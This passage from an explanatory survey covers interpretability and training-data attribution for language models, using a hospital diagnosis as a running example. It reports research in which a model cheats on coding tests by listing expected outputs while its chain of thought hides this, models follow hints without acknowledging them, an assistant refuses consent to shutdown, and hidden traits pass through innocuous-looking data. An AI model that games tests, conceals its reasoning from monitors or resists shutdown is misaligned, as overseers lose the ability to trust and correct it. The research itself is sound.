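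Even when the selector works as intended, its selection is an incomplete explanation. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, point out that these designs guarantee that the selected words suffice for the answer, but not that removing those words would change it, since the rest of the text might support the same answer. The paper adds that these designs generally lose accuracy, partly because the predictor receives less of the input.

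### Answering from one sentence at a time

The model in *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) splits a document into sentences and answers the question from each sentence alone. It then outputs its most confident answer with the sentence that produced it, so it needs no separate selector. Training gives more weight to the loss on sentences where the model is confident, so the model learns to be confident where it is likely to be right.

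This closes the gap. No network reads the whole document, so none can determine the answer first and encode it in the choice of sentence. Deleting a sentence that the model didn't choose can't change the answer, because the chosen sentence still has the highest confidence. If a line about a D-dimer request produced the diagnosis, the model would have to show that line. But the guarantee covers only whole sentences, so if one sentence mentioned both the calf and the request, the model wouldn't show which of them mattered.

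How much accuracy the model loses depends heavily on the task. When checking claims against Wikipedia, it scored 90.1%, compared with 90.2% for an ordinary model that used the full text. On film reviews it scored only 60.6%, compared with 90.1%, though training on human highlights raised its score to 85.8%. Glockner and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to reviews containing evidence for both verdicts, and partly to the small training set and the length of the reviews. Many patient histories also contain conflicting evidence, and the model is poorly suited to diagnoses that depend on a combination of findings, such as a swollen calf, a fast pulse and a recent flight.

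Results on a third dataset show that a faithful explanation can expose bad reasoning. Its questions all require at least two sentences of evidence, yet the one-sentence model scored 66.8%, about the same as the ordinary model's 67.7%. Always guessing the more common label would have scored 57.2%. By the annotators' standard, all of the one-sentence model's correct answers were based on incomplete evidence.

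### Making the answer go through the chain

A chain of thought could take the place of the selected words if the answer could use nothing else. *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, by Jia, Benton and Easley, trains models towards this. It sets three requirements for a prompt $P$, a chain $C$ and an answer $A$:

- The chain is sufficient if someone who has only the chain can predict the answer, so the uncertainty $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
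- It is complete if the prompt adds nothing about the answer once the chain is known, so the mutual information $I(P; A \mid C)$ is close to zero.
- It is necessary if changing the chain changes the answer.

A separate language model estimates the first quantity. For the other two, Jia and colleagues compute $g_t$, the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to token $t$, and compare the prompt's share of the total with the chain's:

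$$\text{direct share} = \frac{\sum_{t \in P} g_t}{\sum_{t} g_t}, \qquad \text{chain share} = \frac{\sum_{t \in C} g_t}{\sum_{t} g_t}.$$

If the gradients add up to 2 over the prompt, 6 over the chain and 2 over the answer's own tokens, the direct share (from the prompt) is 20% and the chain share is 60%. The reasoning counts as faithful when the direct share is low and the chain share is high. Because the shares are computed from sums, a longer chain can get a larger share just by having more tokens.

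To check the measures, Jia and colleagues used questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of its chains, and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model did so in 54.3%. The uncertainty and gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but an alternative measure of necessity, which hides the chain and records how the answer's probabilities shift, ranked the distilled model higher. This is a fairly weak check because it compares only two models.

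The four training methods keep GRPO's usual procedure for writing and scoring chains of thought and change only the parameter update. The update mask hides the prompt from the answer tokens during the update. The gradient mask keeps the prompt visible but blocks the learning signal that would strengthen the direct connection from prompt to answer. CoT Gradient lets only the chain's tokens contribute directly to the update. FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt so that relying on it is less useful.

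They first tested these four methods on the arithmetic problems that come with a professor's usually correct guess. Under ordinary training, a 1-billion-parameter model increasingly followed wrong guesses and seldom mentioned them. All four made the guess appear in the chain much more often, and CoT Gradient also made the model more accurate when the guess was wrong. But a chain counts as mentioning the guess if it contains the guessed number, even if it doesn't credit the professor.

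The result on programming is more convincing. A 4-billion-parameter model was rewarded for repairing faulty code so that it passed tests the model could read. The model learned to cheat by listing the expected outputs, so it passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the chain of thought almost never revealed the cheating. With CoT Gradient, the update mask or FACT, the chain often contained the list, which a monitor could easily spot. The gradient mask didn't help. None of the methods stopped the cheating, and a 12-billion-parameter model behaved much the same way.

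Jia and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. CoT Gradient matched ordinary training in accuracy when no hints were given, and the two models followed wrong hints about equally often. Under ordinary training, the chains acknowledged the hints less often as training went on, but under CoT Gradient the rate held steady. They could not run the two masks on this model because both need a full table of the attention between tokens, which grows with the square of the text's length. CoT Gradient avoids that table but still adds computation.

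Unlike the predictor in an extract-then-predict model, these models can use the whole prompt again at inference, so the training discourages the shortcut but doesn't remove it. A chain can also meet all three requirements and still leave out what prompted it, such as the D-dimer request, because the chain's writer, like the selector, has access to the whole history.

### Answering from named concepts

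A concept bottleneck model puts a layer of named concepts between input and answer. One network turns the patient's history into scores for concepts such as "swollen calf" and "recent long journey", and a second, often very simple, computes the diagnosis from the scores:

$$x \rightarrow c \rightarrow \hat{y}.$$

Training uses labels for the concepts as well as for the diagnosis. Each concept label trains the model to predict a particular variable that it must use to reach its answer, so readable supervision has a more direct role than in ordinary fine-tuning.

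A score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the first network gives "swollen calf" a score of 0.90 when the calf is swollen and 0.92 when the note also contains a D-dimer request. The second network can learn to use that difference. A doctor who corrects the score to 1.00 would remove the information about the request, so an accurate correction could make the diagnosis worse. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that corrections to leaky models can lower accuracy.

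The same paper measures leakage by comparing the model's accuracy with the best accuracy possible from the true concepts alone. If the true concepts allow at most 80% and the model reaches 86%, the extra six points must come from something else. To test for leakage, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead shuffles the concept labels among the training examples and retrains the model. The concepts then contain no information about the answer, so the model should score about 10% on a ten-class image dataset. One existing design that uses continuous scores did much better than chance, which means it was leaking.

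*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that round each concept's score to yes or no before the second step, so the decimals can't carry extra information. The first network might still answer yes to "swollen calf" because of the test request, but a doctor can check that answer by examining the leg. Selected words can't be checked this way, because they are in the note whatever the reason for selecting them.

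This design limits the answer to what is on the list. Some developers therefore add a bypass that carries other information to the second network. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that accuracy can fall substantially when such a model has to rely on the list alone.

### A language model with a concept layer

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs with a built-in concept layer. An automatic annotator labeled about 11 billion passages of training text with concepts from a library of more than 33,000. The model provides three kinds of attribution for its output.

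*Input attribution* estimates how much each word of the prompt mattered by comparing it with a blank. Blanks rarely, if ever, appear in an ordinary language model's training, so its response to one may mean little. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked words, so it is trained to treat a mask as missing information. However, the scores are calculated over a series of steps from the mask to the actual word, and the intermediate steps are blends that never appeared in training. The hospital would therefore do better to mask "D-dimer requested" completely and run the model again.

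*Concept attribution* splits up the logit, the raw score that the model gives a possible next token $y$:

$$\ell_y = \text{known concepts} + \text{unknown concepts} + \text{residual}.$$

The known concepts come from the library, and the model learns three times as many unknown concepts without labels. The residual is whatever is left over. The three parts add up exactly to the logit because the last step of the computation is linear. Suppose "embolism" has a logit of 8.0, with 4.5 from known concepts such as blood clots, 2.5 from unknown concepts and 1.0 from the residual. Known and unknown concepts together then account for 87.5% of the logit, close to the 87.6% average that Madsen and colleagues report before instruction tuning. In this made-up example, known concepts alone account for only 56%.

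*Training-data attribution* retrieves training passages that resemble the output. Madsen and colleagues say that, unlike influence functions, this measures similarity rather than causation. They also argue that the similarities are meaningful by construction if they come from the network that makes the prediction. That argument doesn't cover the system they built, because a different model encoded the stored passages and a learned conversion links the two models.

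Advocates of these models argue that ordinary training rewards only prediction. It gives a network no incentive to organise its computation around concepts people recognise or to respond sensibly to words missing from its input, and it doesn't tie a written chain of thought to the computation behind the answer. Researchers can search a trained model for concepts, but finding one doesn't show that the model uses it. Madsen and colleagues count an attribution as inherently interpretable only if its variables take part in computing the output and it correctly predicts the effect of an intervention. The model must have trained on the kind of altered state that the intervention creates. The variables' names must also describe them accurately, and the named variables must account for a stated share of the output.

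The exact sum meets the first two requirements for changes made in the concept layer. The concept names are less reliable. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. Its contribution is numerically right, but its label is incomplete. None of their four interpretability metrics tests directly for this. One of them, a measure of overlap between known and unknown concepts, worsened from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction tuning. The layer also doesn't show why a concept became active. "Blood clots" might contribute 3 points to the diagnosis because of the calf or the test request, and only changing the input can show which.

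Removing the residual would have forced everything through the concepts, but Madsen and colleagues kept it because removing it in a smaller trial reduced capability too much.

Steerling's base model averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests. Six older open models of similar size, trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling averaged 33.6% on six tests and five comparable models averaged 45.4%. These figures can't show how much of the gap comes from interpretability, because the models also differed in data and amount of computation.

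Smaller experiments compared models with and without the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that doesn't change with scale. But in their fits, loss falls faster with added computation when the layer is present, which taken literally would mean that interpretable models eventually overtake ordinary ones. They attribute the faster fall to their smallest models, where the concept library takes up most of the parameters. That is plausible, but it also means the fits may not accurately predict the layer's effect on performance at 8 billion parameters.

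### More than one checkpoint

Yang proposes a stricter design called generative interpretability. A model must produce several intermediate results before each output, and people must be able to understand what each one means without special tools. Changing an intermediate result must also change the computation that follows. In Yang's example, a customer-service system calculates a refund amount, which an auditor can check and correct before the system pays. A hospital's version might first list the findings, then estimate the risk of a clot, then give a diagnosis.

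By this standard a single concept layer isn't enough, because it shows only one step of many in the computation. Steerling's layer is at the end, so a doctor could see that "blood clots" raised the score for "embolism" but not how the model got from the calf to the clots. Intervening also took extra work. When Madsen and colleagues first tried to push the model towards a concept by adding it in earlier layers, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly they added them. Training the model on such interventions improved the results.

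Yang's proposal leaves opaque networks between its readable checkpoints because neural networks seem to store far more concepts than they have dimensions, and giving each dimension one clear meaning would waste that capacity. One of these networks could still enter "calf swollen" at a checkpoint because it found a D-dimer request. The proposal also needs a vocabulary of concepts and rules broad enough for general use, which nobody has built. Yang presents no trained model, so it is unknown how much accuracy the design would lose.

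| Design | What the design guarantees | What still needs testing | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract-then-predict | Dropped words can't reach the predictor directly | Whether the choice of words signals the answer | Usually some accuracy |
| One sentence at a time | Deleting an unchosen sentence can't change the answer | Which part of the sentence mattered, and whether it is good evidence | From 0.1 points (fact-checking) to about 30 (film reviews) |
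| Strict concept bottleneck | The answer depends only on the concept scores | Whether scores carry extra information, and what activated them | Can be large if the list omits something important |
| Steerling-8B | Contributions to each logit add up exactly | Whether names fit, and what activated each concept | 6 points below the mean of comparable base models, 12 after instruction tuning; cause not isolated |
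| CoT Gradient | Nothing at inference | Whether the answer bypasses the chain, and whether the chain omits an influence | None found on mathematics without hints; extra computation |
| Generative interpretability | Later steps depend on readable checkpoints | Whether the opaque parts fill them in for the right reasons | Unknown |

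## Tracing an answer back to training examples

The hospital could ask which of its 10,000 records led the model to answer "pulmonary embolism". Steerling-8B's built-in attribution only retrieves training passages that resemble the output. The direct test is to remove a record, fine-tune again and see how the probability of the answer changes. Testing every record this way would take 10,000 fine-tuning runs, so researchers usually estimate the change instead.

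### The influence of one record

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics for this purpose. They calculate how the model would respond if one record counted very slightly more in training. Let $z$ be a training record and $z^*$ the new case, here the woman's history together with the answer "pulmonary embolism". If $z$ gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss, the loss on $z^*$ changes at the rate

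$$\mathcal{I}(z, z^*) = \frac{dL(z^*, \hat\theta_\epsilon)}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -\,\nabla_\theta L(z^*, \hat\theta)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta).$$

- $\hat\theta$ is the model's parameters after ordinary training, and $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ the parameters after training with the extra weight.
- $L$ is the loss. For the woman, it is minus the logarithm of the probability of "pulmonary embolism".
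- $\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient of the loss, with one number for each parameter. The symbol $\top$ lays the first gradient on its side so that the product is a single number.
- $H$, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how sharply that loss rises when the parameters move away from $\hat\theta$.

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The record's gradient gives the direction in which the record pulls the parameters. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ converts that pull into a parameter change, which is larger in directions where the rest of the training data constrains the parameters only weakly. Multiplying by the woman's gradient converts the parameter change into a change in her loss. A negative influence means that giving the record more weight would make "pulmonary embolism" more probable. Removing one of $n$ records means setting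 $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted change in her loss is $-\mathcal{I}/n$.

### A line through three points

A model with one parameter is small enough to compare the estimate with the truth by hand. Take the line $\hat y = \theta x$, the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), and the loss $\tfrac12(y - \theta x)^2$. Least squares gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2} = \frac{1 + 4 + 18}{1 + 4 + 9} = \frac{23}{14} \approx 1.64,$$

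so the prediction at $x = 2$ is 3.29. Without the third point, $\hat\theta = 5/5 = 1$ and the prediction is 2. Removing the point therefore changes the prediction by −1.29.

For the estimate, $H$ is the average of $x^2$, or 14/3. The gradient of the third point's loss is $-(6 - 4.93) \times 3 = -3.21$. Since we want the change in a prediction, the derivative of the prediction, which is 2, takes the place of the gradient on the new case. The estimated effect of removal is

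$$\frac13 \times 2 \times \frac{3}{14} \times (-3.21) = -0.46.$$

The estimate has the right sign but is only about a third of the true change. If the third point has a weight $w$ that runs from 1 (present) to 0 (absent), the prediction at $x = 2$ is $2(5 + 18w)/(5 + 9w)$. As $w$ starts to drop from 1, the prediction falls at a rate of 0.46 per unit of weight. The estimate assumes that this rate stays constant, but it rises to 3.6 by the time $w$ reaches 0. The third point supplies 9 of the 14 units in $\sum x^2$, so as its weight shrinks, the remaining total shrinks too, and the same reduction in weight changes the slope more. The formula would have been exact if it had used the 5 units that remain after removal instead of the original 14, giving $-0.46 \times 14/5 = -1.29$.

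In a fit like this, a record that supplied 1% of the total would cause an error of about 1%. The estimate therefore works much better for one record among thousands than for a large group, such as every history that mentions a D-dimer request.

Koh and Liang checked the formula on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They removed the 500 most influential training images one at a time, retrained after each removal, and found that the changes closely matched the predictions. But the theory assumes a bowl-shaped loss and training that has reached the bottom, and language models satisfy neither condition.

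### Billions of parameters

For a model with 8 billion parameters, $H$ would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, which no computer can store, let alone invert. The method that takes the least compute leaves $H$ out and compares the two gradients directly. TRAK compresses the gradients with random projections. EK-FAC splits $H$ by layer and approximates each part with much smaller matrices.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. One test traced a reply in which an assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply. For the largest model, the most influential text was a science fiction passage in which a ship's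 computer seems lonely as its crew prepares to leave. This suggests that larger models generalise from themes as well as wording.

However, Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the training text. They also calculated influence for pretrained models, although the assistant had been fine-tuned, so their search missed any fine-tuning examples that taught it to talk this way. They warn that influence functions poorly match the results of retraining a neural network, and that the estimates describe smaller changes around the trained parameters.

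*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) works backwards through every step of training, without using the Hessian, to compute exactly how a small change in each example's weight would have altered the final model's loss on a chosen case. To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom repeatedly removed a different random 1% of the training examples, retrained the model, and compared its actual loss with the predicted one. For a 2-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match), while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing.

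MAGIC also addresses the earlier problem that the hospital could train twice on the same records and get two different models. Most attribution methods predict how models retrained without a record would behave on average. MAGIC fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so its predictions are about one particular model.

The predictions worsen as the share of training data removed grows towards 20%, for the same reason as in the three-point example. The method also needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and standard procedures often don't. Each answer takes as much computation as three to five training runs. A hospital could do that for one disputed diagnosis but hardly for every patient. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the approach to many cases at once.

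### Finding the documents that taught a fact

An auditor more often wants a short list of the records responsible for an answer than a prediction of how removing random records would change it. The 2026 results on finding those records are mixed.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built a test in which the training documents behind each answer are known. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so only the documents about that function could have taught the model the answer. If $N$ documents teach a fact, an attribution method's score is the share of them that appear among its $N$ highest-ranked documents.

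With one document per fact, TRAK scored about 0.9 and EK-FAC 0.70. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK's score fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC's fell to 0.45. When Yu and colleagues added irrelevant documents that imitated the format of the question, TRAK found almost nothing. A plain word-matching search did well throughout, because each function had a unique name.

Part of this decline may not be an error. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them should change very little, so each one's true influence is small. Similarly, if a hospital had hundreds of rationales about swollen calves, no single record would matter much, although the group might matter a lot.

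But Yu and colleagues also found a real flaw. The evidence in a document usually lies in a few tokens, and the standard score averages it with everything else. Worse, the usual loss nearly ignores tokens that the model has learned well. If $p$ is the probability of the right token, then

$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p) = (1 - p)\; \nabla_\theta\!\left(-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

At $p = 0.99$, the factor $1 - p$ shrinks the gradient to a hundredth of what it would be under the negative log-odds loss. A sentence from which the model learned a fact thoroughly can therefore look unimportant afterwards. In one case, switching to log-odds moved a correct document from rank 1,499 out of 1,500 to rank 12. Combining log-odds with a score based only on each document's top ten tokens raised the simplest method's recall from 0.01 to 1.00 in one setting.

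Changing the loss also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts, where Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. The largest removal lowered accuracy by 40% with the corrected TRAK, compared with 8% with the uncorrected version, and by 46% with the corrected EK-FAC, compared with 30%. These drops are good evidence that the documents mattered as a group. In the researchers' own test, though, every answer was a single token, which is very different from a paragraph of clinical reasoning.

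In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) examined what the top-ranked texts contain. They trained small models on Wikipedia with and without the sentences that support certain facts, then focused on facts that only the model trained on the full data had learned. Only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France in "Paris is the capital of France". 66% mentioned just one, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

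The ranking may be right about those sentences, since a model can guess a capital partly from how often a city's name appears in its training text. By the study's figures, the full model learned about 660 of the facts with enough support in the text, and the model trained without the supporting sentences failed to learn only 261 of these. It learned the rest from indirect evidence, or from evidence that the filter missed. Whether or not the ranking is right, someone who searched the top-ranked texts for the model's source would mostly find sentences that don't state the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, and the models were far smaller than current ones.

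*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effect of deleting or reweighting training examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever attribution method supports their claim. A hospital that receives an attribution report from a vendor should therefore ask which other methods the vendor tried, and whether anyone retrained the model without the listed records.

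### Matching the words

A much faster approach is to search the training data for phrases from the model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the open OLMo models, whose complete training data is public. The largest of these models learned from 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. A search takes about 4.5 seconds because the developers sorted the text in advance.

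OLMoTrace first finds the longest stretches of a reply that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the reply, choosing those made up of the least common words. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, then ranks the documents by how many words they share with the whole conversation. In one example, the model solves a competition problem, and a line of its calculation, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, appears verbatim in the fine-tuning data.

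A match in the training data doesn't establish that the model got the line from there, since it could have worked out the same expression from similar ones. Liu and colleagues say that nobody should read the matches as causes of the output, or as evidence or citations for it. The absence of a match also proves little. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method on code snippets longer than 15 tokens after variables were renamed, because every new name breaks the match.

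For the woman's paragraph, a search would probably find many examples of specialists writing that a clot in the leg can travel to the lung. It would not identify the D-dimer request as a cause, because the search starts from the words the model wrote and the model never mentioned the request.

### Whose sentence is it?

When a student model is trained on text from a teacher model, a sentence it writes may come from the teacher or from what the student already knew. To tell which, *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) computes the probability of each sentence the distilled student writes under three models: the teacher, the student before distillation and the student afterwards. A sentence's probability here is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long sentences aren't at a disadvantage.

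Suppose the distilled model gives a sentence a probability of 0.60. If the teacher gives it 0.55 and the original student gives it 0.10, it counts as a teacher sentence. If those two figures are reversed, it counts as a student sentence. If both give it about 0.30, distillation has boosted a sentence that both models could already write. If all three probabilities are nearly equal, the sentence is shared.

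In three distilled models, teacher sentences and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average. In the two DeepSeek-distilled models, correct answers contained more teacher sentences than wrong ones, while boosted sentences were more common in wrong answers. These are correlations, and easier questions might produce both more correct answers and more text in the teacher's style. A further experiment by Liu, Yan and colleagues gives some support to the idea that teacher sentences help. Training on the solutions richest in teacher sentences raised average mathematics accuracy by 1.7 to 2.5 points over random selection.

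The method can trace a sentence to a model, but not to one training example among thousands. It also doesn't test whether the sentence affected the answer. The hospital couldn't use it on its specialists, because nobody can compute the probability that a cardiologist would have written a given sentence.

### The same influence from two different models

Suppose attribution worked perfectly, and the hospital learned that record 4,127 had made "pulmonary embolism" more probable for this woman. The record mentions a man's swollen calf, a long flight and a request for a D-dimer test. The hospital still wouldn't know which of these details the model had learned from.

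The influence score may not show whether the model relies on the swollen calf or on the request in the note. Let $a = 1$ if the calf is swollen and $b = 1$ if the note mentions the request, and let the model predict the probability of embolism as $\theta_1 a + \theta_2 b$. In the training records the two always occur together, and 80% of the patients with both have an embolism. Any two weights that add up to 0.8 then fit the data equally well. One model might have weights $(0.8,\ 0)$ and rely on the calf alone, while another has $(0,\ 0.8)$ and relies on the request.

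With squared loss, the gradient for a patient with both features is $-(y - 0.8)$ for each weight, in both models. $H$ is also the same in both, because it depends only on the inputs. It has no inverse here, but the usual fix of adding a small constant to its diagonal changes both models' $H$ in the same way. Every record therefore has the same influence on the woman's diagnosis in the two models. But if someone deletes the request from her history, the first model still predicts 0.8, while the second predicts 0.

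Training can produce either model. Each update changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between the weights keeps its initial value. In a large network, the scores of two such models may well differ, but a reader could not necessarily tell from that difference which feature each model uses.

Koh and Liang derived a second formula that estimates the effect of editing a training record instead of removing it. It replaces $\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$ with the difference between the gradients of the edited and original versions. The hospital could use it to estimate what would happen if the phrase "D-dimer requested" had never appeared in the training histories, which would help it decide how to train the next model. For this model and this patient, deleting the phrase from her history is a more direct test and takes one run.

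If the model writes a paragraph of reasoning before the diagnosis, the hospital has to decide which text to trace. The training records that make "embolism" likely after a paragraph about clots may differ from those that made the model likely to write about clots. If the request prompted the paragraph, an attribution for the final word alone would miss the request's effect.

### A fondness for wolves in lists of numbers

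The influential text can also have no recognisable connection with the answer, unlike in the cases so far. Cloud and colleagues described such a case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and set out the steps in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

Researchers instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal and think about it all the time, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards any reply that contains anything but numbers and separators. The researchers fine-tune a student, originally the same model as the teacher, on 10,000 of the remaining lists without showing it the instruction. Then they ask the student for its favourite animal.

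Before training, Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf in 8.9% of its replies. After training on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so in up to 50.4% under Qwen's default system prompt, a short text before each conversation that identifies the model as Qwen. The share reached 97.9% when the prompt in both training and testing identified the model as ChatGPT instead. The effect did not occur for every animal, and dolphins were one exception. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models.

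Traits can also pass through training data other than lists of numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in eight new fine-tuning tasks, though in one of them, summarising text, a preference for whales transferred almost completely and a preference for giraffes not at all. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, used material that included worked solutions to school mathematics problems, which a person could check line by line without finding anything wrong.

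The student may also acquire a trait other than the teacher's exact preference. When Zhao and Zhong gave a teacher a preference for emerald, the student's probability of answering "green" could grow by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75.3% of their 900 comparisons, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. They also cite evidence that harmful training data can look benign and pass checks of its meaning.

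The teacher and student have to be closely related, normally with the same starting parameters. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) propose that an instruction about wolves slightly shifts the numbers the teacher chooses, through accidental connections in its parameters that have nothing to do with what wolves are. In their account, a student with the same connections can learn the shift and pick up the preference along with it, but the numbers don't convey the preference to an unrelated model. To test this, they added random noise to the parameters and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise should have weakened any signal that depended on meaning, but the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another.

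The hospital's specialists share no parameters with its model, so their rationales can't pass on a preference this way. Rationales from a related model could, and training on them is common, since *STaR* and several other methods described earlier train a model on its own output.

### Does it depend on how the student learns?

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is a by-product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular and inexpensive way to fine-tune. LoRA leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. Each table of parameters $W_0$ becomes

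$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, so the rank $r$ limits how complicated the change can be, and $\alpha$ sets its size. For the wolf, under Qwen's default instruction, the effect first rose and then fell with the rank:

| LoRA rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that name the wolf | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

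The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead, and it generally depended on using the same standing instruction in training and in the test. With no instruction in the test, the student that had reached 50.4% named the wolf in 12.9% of its replies. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and an unreliable way to pass on behaviour.

A July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, which *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites, disputes this under the title "Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data". If that is right, the rise and fall in the table partly reflects the choice of training settings. The dispute matters less to a hospital than it might seem, because a hospital would quite likely use LoRA and would normally keep the same standing instruction in training and in use.

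### Looking in the model instead

Readers can sometimes recognise an answer-conditioned rationale because it states the answer early. A list of numbers contains no such clue, and attribution would not help much either. Nief and colleagues cite a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that the effect depends on the few tokens where teacher and student would have predicted different numbers. Even if an attribution method correctly identified those tokens, an auditor would see a number such as 087, with no apparent connection to wolves. Hadley and Gultepe make the same point about tracing the behaviour back to the data.

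The trained model can be more informative than its data. Hadley and Gultepe describe work by Minder and colleagues, who compared a model's activations (its internal values as it processes text) before and after subliminal training and could identify the new preference from the difference. Researchers can use this method without knowing in advance which records to suspect.

Hadley and Gultepe found that this depends on how the teacher acquired its preference. They gave some teachers a written instruction and steered others by adding a vector that represents the animal to their activations. For students of steered teachers, the average change in activations pointed clearly to words such as "Cats" or "Eagle". For students of instructed teachers, it mostly pointed to unrelated fragments, even though these students had acquired the preference at least as strongly.

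They also tried to detect the preference before any fine-tuning, using the gradients that the number lists produced in the original model. When the teacher had been steered with a vector, the average gradient correlated with that vector. An auditor wouldn't have the vector and would have to guess which preferences to test for.

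## What medical models learn from expert and teacher rationales

A clinician can tell whether the claims in a medical rationale are true, whereas a list of three-digit numbers contains no claims to check. If the hospital's 10,000 rationales are medically sound, can its doctors expect the paragraphs the model writes about new patients to be sound too? This matters even if a paragraph had no effect on the diagnosis, because a doctor who reads a false statement about a drug may act on it.

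### How developers make medical reasoning datasets

*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, a survey by Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), calls data written or verified by medical experts the gold standard. Experts' time is expensive, so developers more often distill data from a stronger model.

In *MedReason*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 32,682 questions with rationales. They gave GPT-4o each question with its correct answer and had it pick out the medical terms in both. They then looked up the shortest paths between those terms in a knowledge graph, a database that links diseases, symptoms and drugs. One path runs from difficulty walking through ataxia (loss of coordination) to medulloblastoma, a brain tumour. GPT-4o wrote a rationale from the question, the answer and these paths. Finally, GPT-4o answered each question using the rationale, and they kept the rationales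 that led it to the right answer, roughly 32,000 of 45,000.

The dataset's stated purpose is "faithful and explainable medical problem-solving". But every rationale in it was generated with the answer already given, and one that names the right disease but gets the physiology wrong would pass the filter. Clinicians from seven specialties compared samples of these rationales with ones from an older dataset and mostly preferred the new ones. This is evidence that the new dataset is better, but it doesn't measure how many of its claims are true.

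In *ReasonMed*, Sun, Qian and colleagues (2025) also checked the facts in each rationale. Three models wrote about 1.75 million rationales for 195,000 questions, nine per question. A verifier model then checked each rationale for wrong answers, missed clinical findings and medical errors. If at least five of the nine passed, a ranking model chose the best two. For harder questions, GPT-4o-mini corrected the rationales or OpenAI's o1 wrote new ones. This produced 370,000 examples. Qwen2.5-72B was both the verifier and one of the three writers, so an error it makes consistently could survive the check.

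Developers differ in what they claim for training rationales. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) describes 17,477 rationales about rare diseases, expanded from 500 records that experts annotated by hand, and says training on them will produce "process-explainable diagnostic reasoning." *Lingshu* (2025) more cautiously describes its GPT-4o rationales as weakly supervised annotations, not expert-verified ones. *Med-CoReasoner* (2026) argues that the rationales in MMedBench, a set of medical questions in six languages, lack the uncertainty of real diagnosis because they were produced with the answer already known.

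### Better answers, more wrong steps

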